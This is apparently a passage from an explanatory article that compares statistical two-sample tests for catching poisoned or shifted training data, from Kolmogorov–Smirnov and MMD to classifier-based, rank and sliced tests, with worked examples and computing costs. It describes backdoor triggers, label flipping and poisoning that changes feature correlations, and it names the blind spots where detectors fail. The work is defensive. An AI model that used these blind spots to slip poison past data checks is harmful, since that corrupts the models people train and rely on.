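# Multidimensional and one-dimensional statistical tests for detecting poisoned or shifted training data

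## Comparing new training data with a trusted sample

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. To defend against it before training starts, a developer can keep some data known to be clean (the trusted sample), compare each new delivery (the incoming sample) with it, and refuse the delivery if the two differ by more than chance would explain. The developer compares them with a two-sample test, a statistical procedure for judging whether two samples came from the same distribution. Classical two-sample tests handle one number at a time. An image or email is represented by hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features, so the developer must either run a classical test on each feature separately or use a test that takes all the features together.

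Developers seldom produce all their own training data. The US standards institute NIST (2025) warns that an adversary with a limited budget could control a fraction of the public datasets that others train on.

*Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic arrangement, in which a detection module checks data before it reaches the learning algorithm. The module holds a trusted "safe set", receives an unknown set, and either passes the unknown set on for training or discards it. Each item in either set consists of data and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Cheng and colleagues assume that the safe set comes from the same distribution as the data the model will meet in use. If the safe set is out of date, legitimate new data will look suspicious.

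### Natural shift and poisoning

Data can also shift without an attacker. If x is the input and y its label, their joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives three kinds of shift by holding one factor fixed. Consider a spam filter that is retrained every month. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to labels does not, as when a new customer starts receiving mail in Portuguese. Under prior probability shift, also called label shift, the class proportions change but each class looks the same as before, as when spam rises from 30% to 50% of the mail. Under concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change, as when users come to regard a newsletter as spam. A test on the inputs alone will usually respond to label shift as well as covariate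 shift, because a change in the proportion of spam also changes the overall mix of inputs.

An attacker normally tampers with only part of the data. The poison fraction is the share of the incoming sample that the attacker has inserted or altered. NIST distinguishes attackers by what they control. Some insert new training points or modify existing ones. Some flip labels, which leaves the data itself unchanged, as the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out. In a clean-label attack, the attacker has no control over the labels and alters only the inputs. A backdoor attack plants a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of some images, usually with a label the attacker chooses. The resulting model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Cheng and colleagues also mention an attacker who adds only legitimate points but selects them to bias the model, which is difficult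 for any statistical defence to handle.

A two-sample test cannot tell whether a difference is malicious or accidental, so the developer still has to find the cause after an alarm. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran such tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that its official training and test portions differ. The sixes in the training portion lean slightly to the right. The two-sample test strongly rejected the hypothesis that the portions share a distribution, even though the researchers' own check found that the difference does not harm a classifier.

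### Whole datasets and single points

The alarm also applies to the delivery as a whole. Rabanser and colleagues state that their framework cannot decide whether any given sample belongs to the old distribution, so finding individual poisoned points requires other methods. One of these, *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), first trains a classifier on the suspect dataset and takes its internal representation of each image. It approximates that representation by a weighted mix of clean reference images from the same class (30 per class by default) and keeps the remainder. If the remainders of many images in one class share a component, it flags that class and then the images in it that carry the component most strongly. On each of three image datasets, averaged over the attacks, it caught more than 99.5% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. At a 2% false-positive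 rate, cleaning a set of 50,000 images with 1% poison would discard about 990 clean images along with the 500 poisoned ones.

*SAGE* (2026) uses a verified set of clean and poisoned examples, and removes a candidate image when at least half of its similarity-weighted matches are poisoned. A two-sample test needs neither a model trained on the suspect data nor known examples of poison, but it is weak at detecting small fractions of poison. Rabanser and colleagues found deliveries with only 10% altered images hard to detect and suggested that outlier detection might suit them better. The attacks in the main comparison by Yang and colleagues typically poisoned 1% or 5% of the training set and succeeded on more than 80% of triggered inputs. These results are only roughly comparable, since a trigger can be more conspicuous than a rotated digit, but a test probably has to detect changes in a much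 smaller share of the data to be useful against backdoors.

### Two one-dimensional tests on twelve numbers

Suppose the feature is the number of links in an email, with six emails in each sample:

- trusted: 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12
- incoming: 6, 8, 10, 11, 13, 14

The Mann–Whitney test compares every trusted value with every incoming value, 36 pairs here, and counts how often the trusted value is smaller, with a tie counting as one half. The values 2, 4 and 5 lie below all six incoming values, 7 lies below five of them, 9 below four and 12 below two. The statistic is U = 6 + 6 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 29. Dividing by 36 gives 0.81, an estimate of P(X < Y), the probability that a random trusted value X is smaller than a random incoming value Y. If both samples came from the same distribution, U would be 18 on average.

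Whether 29 is surprisingly far from 18 depends on how much U varies by chance. The null hypothesis is that both samples came from the same distribution. If it is true, any six of the twelve values were equally likely to be the trusted ones. A permutation test reassigns the tags "trusted" and "incoming" and recomputes the statistic each time. There are 924 ways to pick six values from twelve, few enough to try them all, and 86 of them give a U at least 11 away from 18. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so p = 86/924 = 0.093. A developer who raises an alarm at p ≤ 0.05 would accept this delivery.

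With realistic sample sizes nobody can enumerate the reassignments, so the test draws some at random. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, use the standard formula

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1},$$

where B is the number of random reassignments and k the number of them whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. With B = 999 and k = 19, p is 0.02. No p-value from 999 reassignments can fall below 0.001.

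The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test starts from each sample's empirical distribution function, which gives the share of the sample at or below any given value. One goes through the twelve values in ascending order and notes the gap between the two samples' shares at each value.

| Value | Sample | Trusted share | Incoming share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | trusted | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 4 | trusted | 2/6 | 0 | 2/6 |
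| 5 | trusted | 3/6 | 0 | 3/6 |
| 6 | incoming | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| 7 | trusted | 4/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 8 | incoming | 4/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| 9 | trusted | 5/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| 10 | incoming | 5/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 11 | incoming | 5/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| 12 | trusted | 6/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 |
| 13 | incoming | 6/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 14 | incoming | 6/6 | 6/6 | 0 |

The KS statistic is the largest gap, here 3/6 = 0.5. Of the 924 reassignments, 438 give a gap at least that large, so p = 0.47. The incoming values are fairly consistently higher. Mann–Whitney adds up this difference over all the pairs, while KS uses only the largest gap. In practice, KS rarely needs permutations. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) note in *One or two things we know about concept drift* that under the null hypothesis the distribution of the largest gap does not depend on how the data are distributed, so the p-value can be calculated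 with a formula.

On larger samples, Mann–Whitney can become the weaker test. As the samples grow, U divided by the number of pairs converges to P(X < Y) and carries no other information about the two distributions. If P(X < Y) is exactly 1/2, the alarm rate will not approach 1 as more data is added, however different the distributions are. For example, if the trusted values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the incoming values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, then P(X < Y) = 1/2 by symmetry and Mann–Whitney is of no use. Cheng and colleagues defeat the test with poison at just two symmetric points.

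KS has no such blind spot in one dimension. Two different distributions must have different distribution functions somewhere, and the empirical functions converge to the true ones, so KS will detect any difference given enough data. In the example, the true functions are 0.16 apart at their widest. For two large samples of n points each, the gap needed for an alarm at the 5% level is roughly 1.36 √(2/n), which is 0.19 at n = 100 and 0.06 at n = 1,000. Smaller differences can require far more data. If an attacker's poison makes up 1% of the data and the rest is unchanged, no distribution function can move by more than 0.01, and the threshold falls to 0.01 only at about 37,000 points per sample.

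### False alarms, power and many features

The false alarm rate is the probability that a test raises an alarm when the distributions are the same. Under this null hypothesis, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a developer who refuses every delivery with p ≤ 0.05 will refuse about 50 of every 1,000 clean ones. Power is the probability of an alarm when the distributions differ, and it depends on the size of the difference and the number of points. A stricter threshold lowers both the false alarm rate and the power. Suppose a normally distributed feature has standard deviation 1 and its mean has risen by 0.3. A comparison of means at the 5% level then has power of about 0.56 with 100 points per sample and 0.99 with 400.

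Coordinate-wise testing, which runs a one-dimensional test on every feature, raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent features and no change in any of them, the chance that at least one test gives p ≤ 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 features, each test must then give p ≤ 0.0025, and the overall false alarm rate stays at or below 5% however the features depend on one another. Rabanser and colleagues chose this correction because they could not make strong assumptions about the dependence. Their MNIST images have 784 pixels, which puts the threshold near 0.00006, and the difference between the two sets of sixes had a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below that. A permutation test would need more than 15,000 reassignments per pixel to report a p-value below the threshold, so using the KS formula saves a lot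 of computing.

### What separate features cannot show

Bonferroni reduces power somewhat, but more data can make up for the loss. A change only in how features relate to one another is a worse problem, because testing each feature separately cannot detect it with any amount of data. Suppose two features are each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0 in the trusted sample and 0.5 in the incoming sample. Each feature alone has the same distribution in both samples, so if KS or any other one-dimensional test is applied to each feature with a valid correction, the overall alarm rate cannot exceed the false alarm rate at any sample size.

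The joint distributions still differ, since both features are positive for 25% of the trusted points and 33% of the incoming ones. The sum of the two features has variance 2 in the trusted sample and 3 in the incoming one, so KS applied to the sum would detect the change with enough data. Mann–Whitney applied to the sum would still not detect it, because both sums are symmetric around 0.

Hinder and colleagues tested an example similar to this one, in which the correlation between Gaussian features changed sign partway through a stream of data. Over 500 runs of each set-up, feature-wise KS performed close to chance. They did not see this problem in the kernel-based methods, which compare points on all features at once. An attacker can exploit the same weakness. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) demonstrates poisoning that changes the association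 between chosen features while leaving each feature's distribution unchanged.

### Where the labels go

Label flipping can also change the relationship between inputs and labels without changing the distribution of either. Suppose a delivery holds 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails, and an attacker swaps the labels of 50 from each group. The emails are unchanged, so no test on the inputs alone can detect the attack. Adding the label as another column in coordinate-wise testing doesn't help either, because there are still 500 of each label. It would help against an attacker who flips labels in only one direction.

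The developer can include the label in the tested vector and use a test that is sensitive to the joint distribution, or compare the inputs separately within each class. Suppose the word "prize" occurs in 40% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. Before the swap, 10 of the 500 emails labelled legitimate contain it. Afterwards 29 do, a difference that even a one-dimensional test within that class could detect.

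Maia Polo and colleagues set out separate null hypotheses for the pair (X, Y), for X, for Y, for X given Y and for Y given X. They measure each difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a quantity that is zero only when two distributions coincide, and the pieces add up:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{X,Y} = \mathrm{KL}_{Y|X} + \mathrm{KL}_{X} = \mathrm{KL}_{X|Y} + \mathrm{KL}_{Y}.$$

In the balanced swap, the KL divergences for X and for Y are both zero, so the whole difference comes from the two conditional terms, X given Y and Y given X. The test of X given Y shuffles the tags that mark each point's source dataset, but only among points with the same label, so a legitimate change in the amount of spam doesn't raise an alarm by itself. With discrete labels, this procedure keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level. The guarantee for the test of Y given X is only approximate, because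 that test relies on an estimate of how labels depend on inputs.

Testing each class separately has two drawbacks when coordinates are also tested one at a time. MNIST has ten digit classes, so the number of tests rises from 784 to 7,840, which makes the Bonferroni threshold ten times stricter, and each test compares only about a tenth of the points.

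## How multidimensional tests work and what they cost

A multidimensional test compares whole points, so it can detect changes in how features relate, but it takes more computing time. KS only has to sort the pooled values of a feature, and sorting 100,000 values takes about 1.7 million comparisons. Repeating this for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image takes 1.3 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in a minute or less. Many multidimensional tests instead compare every point with every other, and 100,000 points form 5 billion pairs.

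Write n for the number of trusted points, m for the number of incoming points, N for their sum and d for the number of features. The worked costs all assume 50,000 points per sample, so N = 100,000. To see how the statistics behave, take eight points with two features each:

- trusted: (0, 0), (1, 1), (4, 4), (5, 5)
- incoming: (0, 5), (1, 4), (4, 1), (5, 0)

Each feature takes the values 0, 1, 4 and 5 once in each sample, so testing each feature separately finds no difference. But the two features rise together in the trusted sample, while in the incoming sample one falls as the other rises.

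### Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two points are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where the bandwidth h sets how quickly similarity fades. Identical points score 1, points a distance h apart score 0.61, and points 2h apart score 0.14. If two samples come from the same distribution, a trusted point should be about as similar to an incoming point as to another trusted point. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD for samples of any two sizes:

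$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq j'} k(y_j,y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

This is the average similarity within the trusted sample, plus the average within the incoming sample, minus twice the average between them. The example uses the eight points and h = 2. Of the six pairs within the trusted sample, two join close neighbours and have a similarity of 0.78, while the other four have similarities of 0.11 or less, so the average is 0.284. The incoming sample has the same set of distances and so the same average. The similarity between trusted and incoming points averages 0.152 over 16 pairs. The estimate is therefore 2 × 0.284 − 2 × 0.152, or about 0.26.

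There are 70 ways to label four of the eight points "trusted", and 6 of them give a value at least this large, so p = 6/70 = 0.086. The six are the actual split, the split into left and right halves, and the split into top and bottom halves, each counted twice because swapping the two samples doesn't change the statistic.

KS has a formula for its threshold in one dimension, but MMD does not. Under the null hypothesis, the MMD statistic multiplied by N converges to a complicated distribution that depends on the data (Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey, *Cheap Permutation Testing*, 2025), so developers usually set the threshold by permutation.

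MMD can miss some differences between distributions, depending on the kernel. A kernel implicitly turns each point into a long list of derived features, and MMD is the distance between the two samples' averages of those lists. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = x·y, the derived features are just the original ones, so MMD is the distance between the two means and misses every other difference. *Refereeing the Referees* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2024) uses the fourth power of a linear expression as its kernel. This compares averages of products of up to four features, so it cannot distinguish distributions that differ only in averages of larger products. A kernel is called characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian, Laplace and Matérn kernels are all characteristic (Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample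 Test with Permutations*), so MMD with any of them can detect any difference given enough data.

That guarantee holds for every fixed bandwidth h, but the amount of data the test needs can vary a lot with h. If h is very small, almost every pair scores near zero and the test has little to average. If h is very large, the Gaussian kernel behaves like one minus a multiple of the squared distance, so MMD mostly compares means. A common default, the median heuristic, sets h to the median distance between pooled points. The permutation test remains valid because this median doesn't depend on which points are trusted. Chatalic and colleagues estimate the median from 2,000 randomly chosen points.

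For the eight points, the median distance is 4.1. With this bandwidth, the estimate drops to −0.07 and p rises from 0.086 to 0.77. An unbiased estimate of zero must sometimes fall below zero. The wider kernel blurs the small clusters at the corners that distinguish the samples. Eight points are an extreme case, but poison that forms tight clusters could cause the same problem in a large delivery. The heuristic does better on shifts in the mean. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) proved in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* that, for high-dimensional data, any bandwidth larger than the median gives about the same power against these shifts. A developer who does not know what kind of change to expect can run the test at several bandwidths and combine the results.

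Energy distance replaces similarity with ordinary distance:

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|,$$

where X and X′ are independent trusted points and Y and Y′ independent incoming ones. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues treat it and MMD as members of one family, with the negative distance in place of the kernel. It is also zero only for identical distributions, provided that the expected distances are finite, a condition stated in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021). There is no bandwidth to choose, but that also means the developer can't adjust it to small clusters. On the eight points it gives p = 0.77, the same as MMD with the median bandwidth.

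Computing either statistic takes a number of operations proportional to N²d, as *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes for MMD. The full kernel matrix for 100,000 points has 10 billion entries and fills 80 GB in double precision, or about half that if the computer stores each symmetric pair once. Each permutation regroups the 10 billion entries and adds them up again, so 999 permutations take about 10 trillion additions. If the matrix doesn't fit in memory, the computer must also recalculate every similarity for every permutation.

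### Cheaper versions of MMD

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to skip most of the pairs. A block test, introduced in *B-tests* (2013), splits the data into blocks, computes the unbiased MMD within each block and averages the results. With 200 blocks, each containing 250 trusted and 250 incoming points, the kernel matrices have 50 million entries instead of 10 billion. The average of many independent block values is approximately normal, so the developer can take the threshold from a normal table instead of running permutations. The linear-time version uses the smallest possible blocks, with two points per sample, and needs only about 100,000 similarities.

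The linear-time and block statistics are noisier than the full one because they average over fewer pairs. When the samples share a distribution, the standard deviation of the linear-time statistic is √(n − 1) times that of the full one, or 224 times at 50,000 points per sample. For the block statistic with blocks of 250, the factor is 14. A difference that is clear in the full statistic can therefore be lost in the noise of the other two. Ramdas and colleagues found that power increases smoothly with computation across the linear-time, block and full versions. Chatalic and colleagues cite a proof that statistics of this kind reach the best possible power only if their computation grows as N², as it does for the full statistic.

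Two other methods keep all the points but describe each one by a short list of numbers. For random Fourier features, the developer draws ℓ random vectors w and computes cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) for every point x. If w comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/h in each coordinate, the average of cos(w·(x − y)) over all possible w equals the Gaussian kernel. The squared difference between the two samples' average lists therefore approximates the squared MMD. With ℓ = 1,000, the computer calculates 100 million products w·x rather than 10 billion similarities. But two different distributions can have the same average cosines and sines for every w drawn, so a test with a fixed set of vectors misses some differences that the full Gaussian kernel would detect with enough data. Drawing more vectors as the samples grow fixes this but takes more computation.

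The Nyström method selects ℓ of the pooled points as landmarks and represents every point by a short list of its similarities to the landmarks. It multiplies each list by a matrix that corrects for similarities among the landmarks, then measures the distance between the two samples' average lists. With ℓ = √N, about 316, this takes about 32 million similarities and 10 billion multiplications for the correction. The permutations reuse the lists. Chatalic and colleagues point out that the computer never has to hold all the lists in memory, because it can add each one to running totals for every permutation in a single pass.

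The computer must draw landmarks from the pooled data without regard to the tags, because otherwise the exact control of false alarms no longer applies. Drawing them uniformly can miss the poison. If 1% of the incoming sample is poison, it makes up 0.5% of the pooled points, and 316 uniformly drawn landmarks contain none of it about one time in five. A tight, distant cluster would then register only weakly. Chatalic and colleagues favour selection by leverage scores, which gives unusual points a better chance of being chosen. They prove that, under assumptions about the kernel and the data, enough landmarks chosen this way preserve the best achievable rate of detection as the samples grow.

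They also compared the methods on three-dimensional Gaussian data with altered correlations and on simulated particle collisions. At equal computing time, the Nyström test matched random Fourier features and had more power than compress-then-test, a method that reduces each sample to a small representative subset. On samples small enough for the exact MMD, they saw no loss of power from the approximation. The smaller of the two collision admixtures was 5% of one sample, so these experiments don't show how the test performs at a poison fraction of 1%.

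Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead reduce the computation needed for the permutations. They divide each sample into bins and reassign whole bins rather than single points. With 200 bins of 500 points, the computer adds up the kernel entries for each pair of bins once and stores the 40,000 sums in a 320 kB table. The 999 permutations then take 40 million additions instead of 10 trillion. Under the null hypothesis the bins are interchangeable, just as the points are, so the test still controls false alarms exactly. There are fewer distinct reassignments, but the researchers prove that the power stays close to that of an ordinary permutation test even when the number of bins does not grow with N. The method still requires a first pass over all 5 billion pairs, so it suits a developer who has enough computing power to calculate the statistic once but not a thousand times.

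### Nearest neighbours and spanning trees

Other tests use only the closest pairs. A nearest-neighbour test finds the k nearest neighbours of every pooled point and counts how many come from the same sample as that point. If the distributions are the same and the samples are equally large, about half of the neighbours should. In the example with k = 1, all eight points have their nearest neighbour in their own sample. Only the six splits that keep the four corner pairs together give a count that high, so p is again 0.086.

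A minimum spanning tree connects all the points with N − 1 edges whose total length is as small as possible. In 1979 Jerome Friedman and Lawrence Rafsky proposed building this tree on the pooled points and counting the edges that join a trusted point to an incoming one. Under the null hypothesis the expected count is 2nm/N, and a much lower count suggests that each sample occupies its own region. The tree for the eight points has four short edges within the corner pairs and three longer edges between corners. Only the longer edges cross between samples, so the count is 3, compared with an expected 4. Of the 70 reassignments, 26 have three crossings or fewer, which gives p = 0.37. The nearest-neighbour count did better here because it ignores the long edges. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) uses a denser graph built from five trees, which includes more of the close pairs.

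Plain crossing counts can do badly when one sample is more spread out than the other in many dimensions. The nearest neighbours of the spread-out points then tend to lie in the compact sample, and these extra crossings offset the missing ones elsewhere. Hao Chen and Friedman's 2017 test handles this case better by counting the edges within each sample separately. Lan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum-of-Differences Test for Comparing Multivariate K-Sample Distributions*, instead connect any two points closer than a set distance. For each point, they compare the share of its own sample it connects to with the share of the other sample, and take the largest standardized difference. In their two-sample simulations, this test usually detected changes in covariance or shape better than the tree-based tests, but it was worse at detecting changes in the mean when there were many features.

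Reassigning the tags doesn't move any points, so the graph stays the same and each permutation only requires recounting its edges. A spanning tree on 100,000 points has 99,999 edges. Building the graph takes much longer. In a few dimensions a search index can find neighbours quickly, but with hundreds of features the computer often has to calculate all 5 billion distances. It doesn't have to store them, so memory is less of a problem than for MMD.

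### Classifier two-sample tests

A developer can also train a classifier to tell incoming points from trusted ones. If it does better than chance on points it was not trained on, the distributions differ. The developer can use any classifier that works well on the type of data, such as a neural network for images. The most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under each. Grossi and colleagues explain that classifiers are appealing because a good one approximates this ratio without requiring either distribution to be known.

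A flexible classifier can memorize its training points, so high accuracy on them is not by itself evidence that the samples differ. If the developer trains on half of each sample, only 25,000 points per sample are left for the test. Holding out fewer would improve the classifier but make its measured accuracy noisier. To use every point for both training and testing, the developer has to retrain the classifier for each permutation, so 199 permutations require 200 training runs, counting the original.

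Suppose the developer holds out half of the data. If the trusted and incoming data don't differ, the accuracy over 50,000 held-out points has mean 50% and a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points, so the 5% threshold is 50.37%. Now suppose 1% of the incoming sample is poison that looks nothing like clean data. The best possible classifier labels the poison "incoming" and everything else "trusted", and its accuracy is 50.5%. A classifier that recognizes only half of the poison reaches 50.25%, which is below the threshold, so it doesn't trigger an alarm.

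The developer can set a better threshold by permuting the tags of the held-out points, without retraining. In the second case, all 125 held-out points that the classifier labelled "incoming" are incoming. If the samples shared a distribution, only about half would be. The permutation test would easily detect this, while the usual formula treats all 50,000 predictions as independent coin flips.

The shifts a classifier-based test misses depend on the model it uses. In the earlier example of two standard normal features whose correlation rises from 0 to 0.5, logistic regression on the raw features cannot detect the change because the means are equal. More data only brings its predictions closer to a constant. A model that can multiply the two features would detect the change. However, Grossi and colleagues warn that very flexible classifiers may reject samples over minor differences and that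 a strong rejection can be hard to interpret. For a developer, this means more alarms over harmless shifts.

### Ranks from optimal transport

The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the values, so its threshold does not depend on how the data are distributed. Points with several features have no natural order, and ranking each feature separately does not make the threshold exactly independent of the distribution. *Multivariate Distribution-Free Nonparametric Testing* (Huang and Sen, 2025) lists this method among several older definitions of multivariate rank that have the same problem.

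The newer definition uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one set of points onto another as efficiently as possible. The developer fixes N grid positions in advance, spread evenly over a unit square or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The computer then matches each pooled point to exactly one grid position in the way that minimizes the sum of squared distances. The matched grid position is the point's rank. In one dimension with the grid 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, this matching puts the values in ascending order and gives the ordinary ranks.

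A small two-dimensional example has the grid positions (0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.75), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75) and the pooled points (1, 1), (2, 9), (8, 3) and (9, 10). The optimal matching assigns the points to these positions in the order listed, so (1, 1) is ranked low in both coordinates, and (2, 9) is ranked low in the first and high in the second. If the last point were (900, 1000), it would still be assigned to (0.75, 0.75), so outliers have limited influence.

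The matching does not use the tags, so under the null hypothesis any n grid positions are equally likely to be the trusted ranks. Since the developer chose the grid in advance, the null distribution of any statistic computed from the ranks depends only on the grid and the two sample sizes, whatever continuous distribution the data come from. The developer can simulate the threshold once by shuffling grid positions and reuse it for every delivery of the same size, whereas an MMD permutation test needs new permutations for each delivery.

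Huang and Sen describe a multivariate rank-sum test based on the squared distance between the two samples' mean ranks:

$$T = \frac{nm}{n+m}\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R(y_j)\right\|^2.$$

It is suited to shifts in location but, like Mann–Whitney, can miss other differences. If both distributions are symmetric about the same centre, as in the correlation example, their mean ranks converge to the same value, so collecting more data doesn't help. Rank energy avoids this by computing the energy distance between the ranks instead of comparing only their means. Bin Masud, Lyu and Aeron (2021), in *Soft and subspace robust multivariate rank tests*, describe this version with a grid built from a Halton sequence, a standard method for spreading points evenly.

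The matching takes a lot of time and memory. The running time of standard exact algorithms grows roughly as the cube of the number of points, so doubling the number of points makes the matching take about eight times as long. Matching 100,000 pooled points takes on the order of 10¹⁵ operations, or about 12 days at a billion operations per second. The table of distances between points and grid positions takes another 80 GB of memory.

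Bin Masud and colleagues reduce the computation by adding an entropy term, which lets each point spread its match over several grid positions. The point's "soft rank" is the weighted average of those positions. The computer finds the weights by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of an N × N matrix, which still takes 10 billion steps per round but avoids the cubic growth. Soft ranks no longer fill the grid exactly, so their distribution depends a little on the data, though the effect was small in the researchers' simulations when the entropy term had little weight. Permuting the tags after computing the soft ranks makes the false alarm rate exact again, but the developer can no longer reuse the threshold.

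### Sliced tests

A sliced test projects the points onto many directions and applies a one-dimensional test to each projection. It is based on the Cramér–Wold theorem that two distributions are identical if all their one-dimensional projections are. In the eight-point example, projecting onto the direction (1, 1) adds the two features. The trusted sums are 0, 2, 8 and 10, and the incoming sums are all 5, so the KS gap is 0.5, although it is 0 for each feature alone.

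Grossi and colleagues average the KS statistics over K random directions:

$$t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\theta}\sqrt{\frac{nm}{n+m}}\;\max_u \left|F^{\theta}(u) - G^{\theta}(u)\right|,$$

where F^θ and G^θ are the empirical distribution functions of the two samples after projection onto θ. They also test the sliced Wasserstein distance, which for equal sample sizes sorts both sets of projected values and averages the gaps between values of the same rank. Their third variant averages KS over the original features without any projection. It is the cheapest of the three but shares the blind spot of coordinate-wise testing.

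KS has a known null distribution in each direction, but results from different directions are dependent, so their average has no universal threshold. To set one for a particular test, a developer can permute the tags while keeping the directions fixed, or compare many pairs of samples drawn from trusted data. For 100 directions and 784 features, the projections take about 8 billion multiplications and the sorting takes 170 million comparisons. The test requires storing the projected values, but not an N × N matrix.

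A sliced test can miss a difference that lies in directions the developer didn't draw. More commonly, projection dilutes the difference. With 784 independent features of equal variance, a random direction gives each feature a weight of about 1/28, so if one feature shifts by one standard deviation, a typical projection shifts by only about 0.036 standard deviations. Coordinate-wise KS would detect this shift much more easily, so the original features are worth including among the directions. Sliced tests are better suited to differences that involve many features.

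### Kolmogorov–Smirnov in several dimensions

John Peacock (1983) and Giovanni Fasano and Alberto Franceschini (1987) also extended KS directly to multiple dimensions, for use in astronomy. In two dimensions, a vertical and a horizontal line divide the plane into four quadrants, and the statistic is the largest difference in any quadrant between the two samples' shares of points. For the eight points, lines through (1, 1) put half of the trusted points and none of the incoming points in the lower-left quadrant, counting points on the lines, so the difference there is 0.5.

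Peacock's test uses every combination of an observed horizontal coordinate with an observed vertical one, which gives up to 10 billion crossing points for 100,000 pooled points. Fasano and Franceschini use only the data points themselves. This reduces the number to 100,000, although a simple implementation still compares each point with every other. Unlike the ordinary KS statistic, both statistics have null distributions that change with the correlation between the features. A permutation test solves this but requires repeating the count for each permutation.

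KS remains a reasonable choice for two or three features, but neither version scales to many. With d features there are 2^d regions around each crossing point, so with 17 or more features the regions outnumber the pooled points. Most regions then hold one point or none, and the gaps give little information about the distributions. Ramdas and colleagues give this difficulty of estimating distribution functions as the main reason KS has seen limited use in higher dimensions.

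### Deep Gaussianization

*Population Anomaly Detection through Deep Gaussianization* (Tolpin, 2018) transforms the data so that one-dimensional tests are enough, or nearly enough. Tolpin trains an adversarial autoencoder on the trusted sample. An encoder network compresses each record into a few numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the record from them. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the encoded records from independent standard normal values, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. After training, each coordinate of the encoded trusted data should look standard normal and unrelated to the others. Tolpin then encodes the incoming sample, applies KS to each coordinate, and adds up the results or takes the largest.

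Tolpin tried this on about two million card payments from one month. Each payment became a list of 415 numbers, which the encoder reduced to 8. He trained one model for each of the 168 hours of the week and compared every model with every hour. The same hour on different days looked similar, and weekdays resembled each other more than they resembled weekends. These patterns are plausible, but they don't show how often the method would miss deliberate manipulation.

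Tolpin argues that the coordinates can be tested separately because they are independent. This is true of trusted data under a perfect encoder, but may not be true of the incoming sample. If two encoded coordinates each remain standard normal but become correlated, KS on each coordinate misses the change, just as it would on raw features. The test also cannot detect a trigger that the encoder discards. A developer could test for such correlations by running MMD instead of KS on the 8 encoded numbers. Each similarity would take less computation than on raw features, but the number of pairs would stay the same.

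Imperfect encoding also affects the threshold. With 50,000 incoming points, the 5% threshold for a single coordinate's KS comparison with an exact normal distribution is 0.006. If clean data deviate from normality by more than that after encoding, a clean delivery will probably trigger an alarm. It's safer to compare the incoming points with encoded trusted points that the developer kept out of training. Training takes the most computation. After that, each new delivery needs one pass through the encoder and 8 sorts, which take about 13 million comparisons in total.

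The method can also help locate suspicious points after an alarm. Tolpin retrains the discriminator to separate the encoded incoming sample from random normal values, then ranks the points by the discriminator's output. *Unsupervised Anomaly and Change Detection with Multivariate Gaussianization* (Padrón-Hidalgo, Laparra and Camps-Valls, 2022) applies a related transformation to satellite images and marks pixels as changed if they have a low probability under the earlier image.

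The table gives the approximate amount of computation each test needs, excluding any repeated permutations. K is the number of directions, ℓ is the number of frequencies or landmarks, and b is the number of points per sample in a block.

| Test | Blind spots and weaknesses | Threshold | Cost grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise KS | Changes only in how features relate | Formula, with Bonferroni correction | dN log N |
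| MMD, Gaussian kernel | No blind spots; a poor bandwidth lowers power | Permutation | N²d |
| Energy distance | None if expected distances are finite; weak on small clusters | Permutation | N²d |
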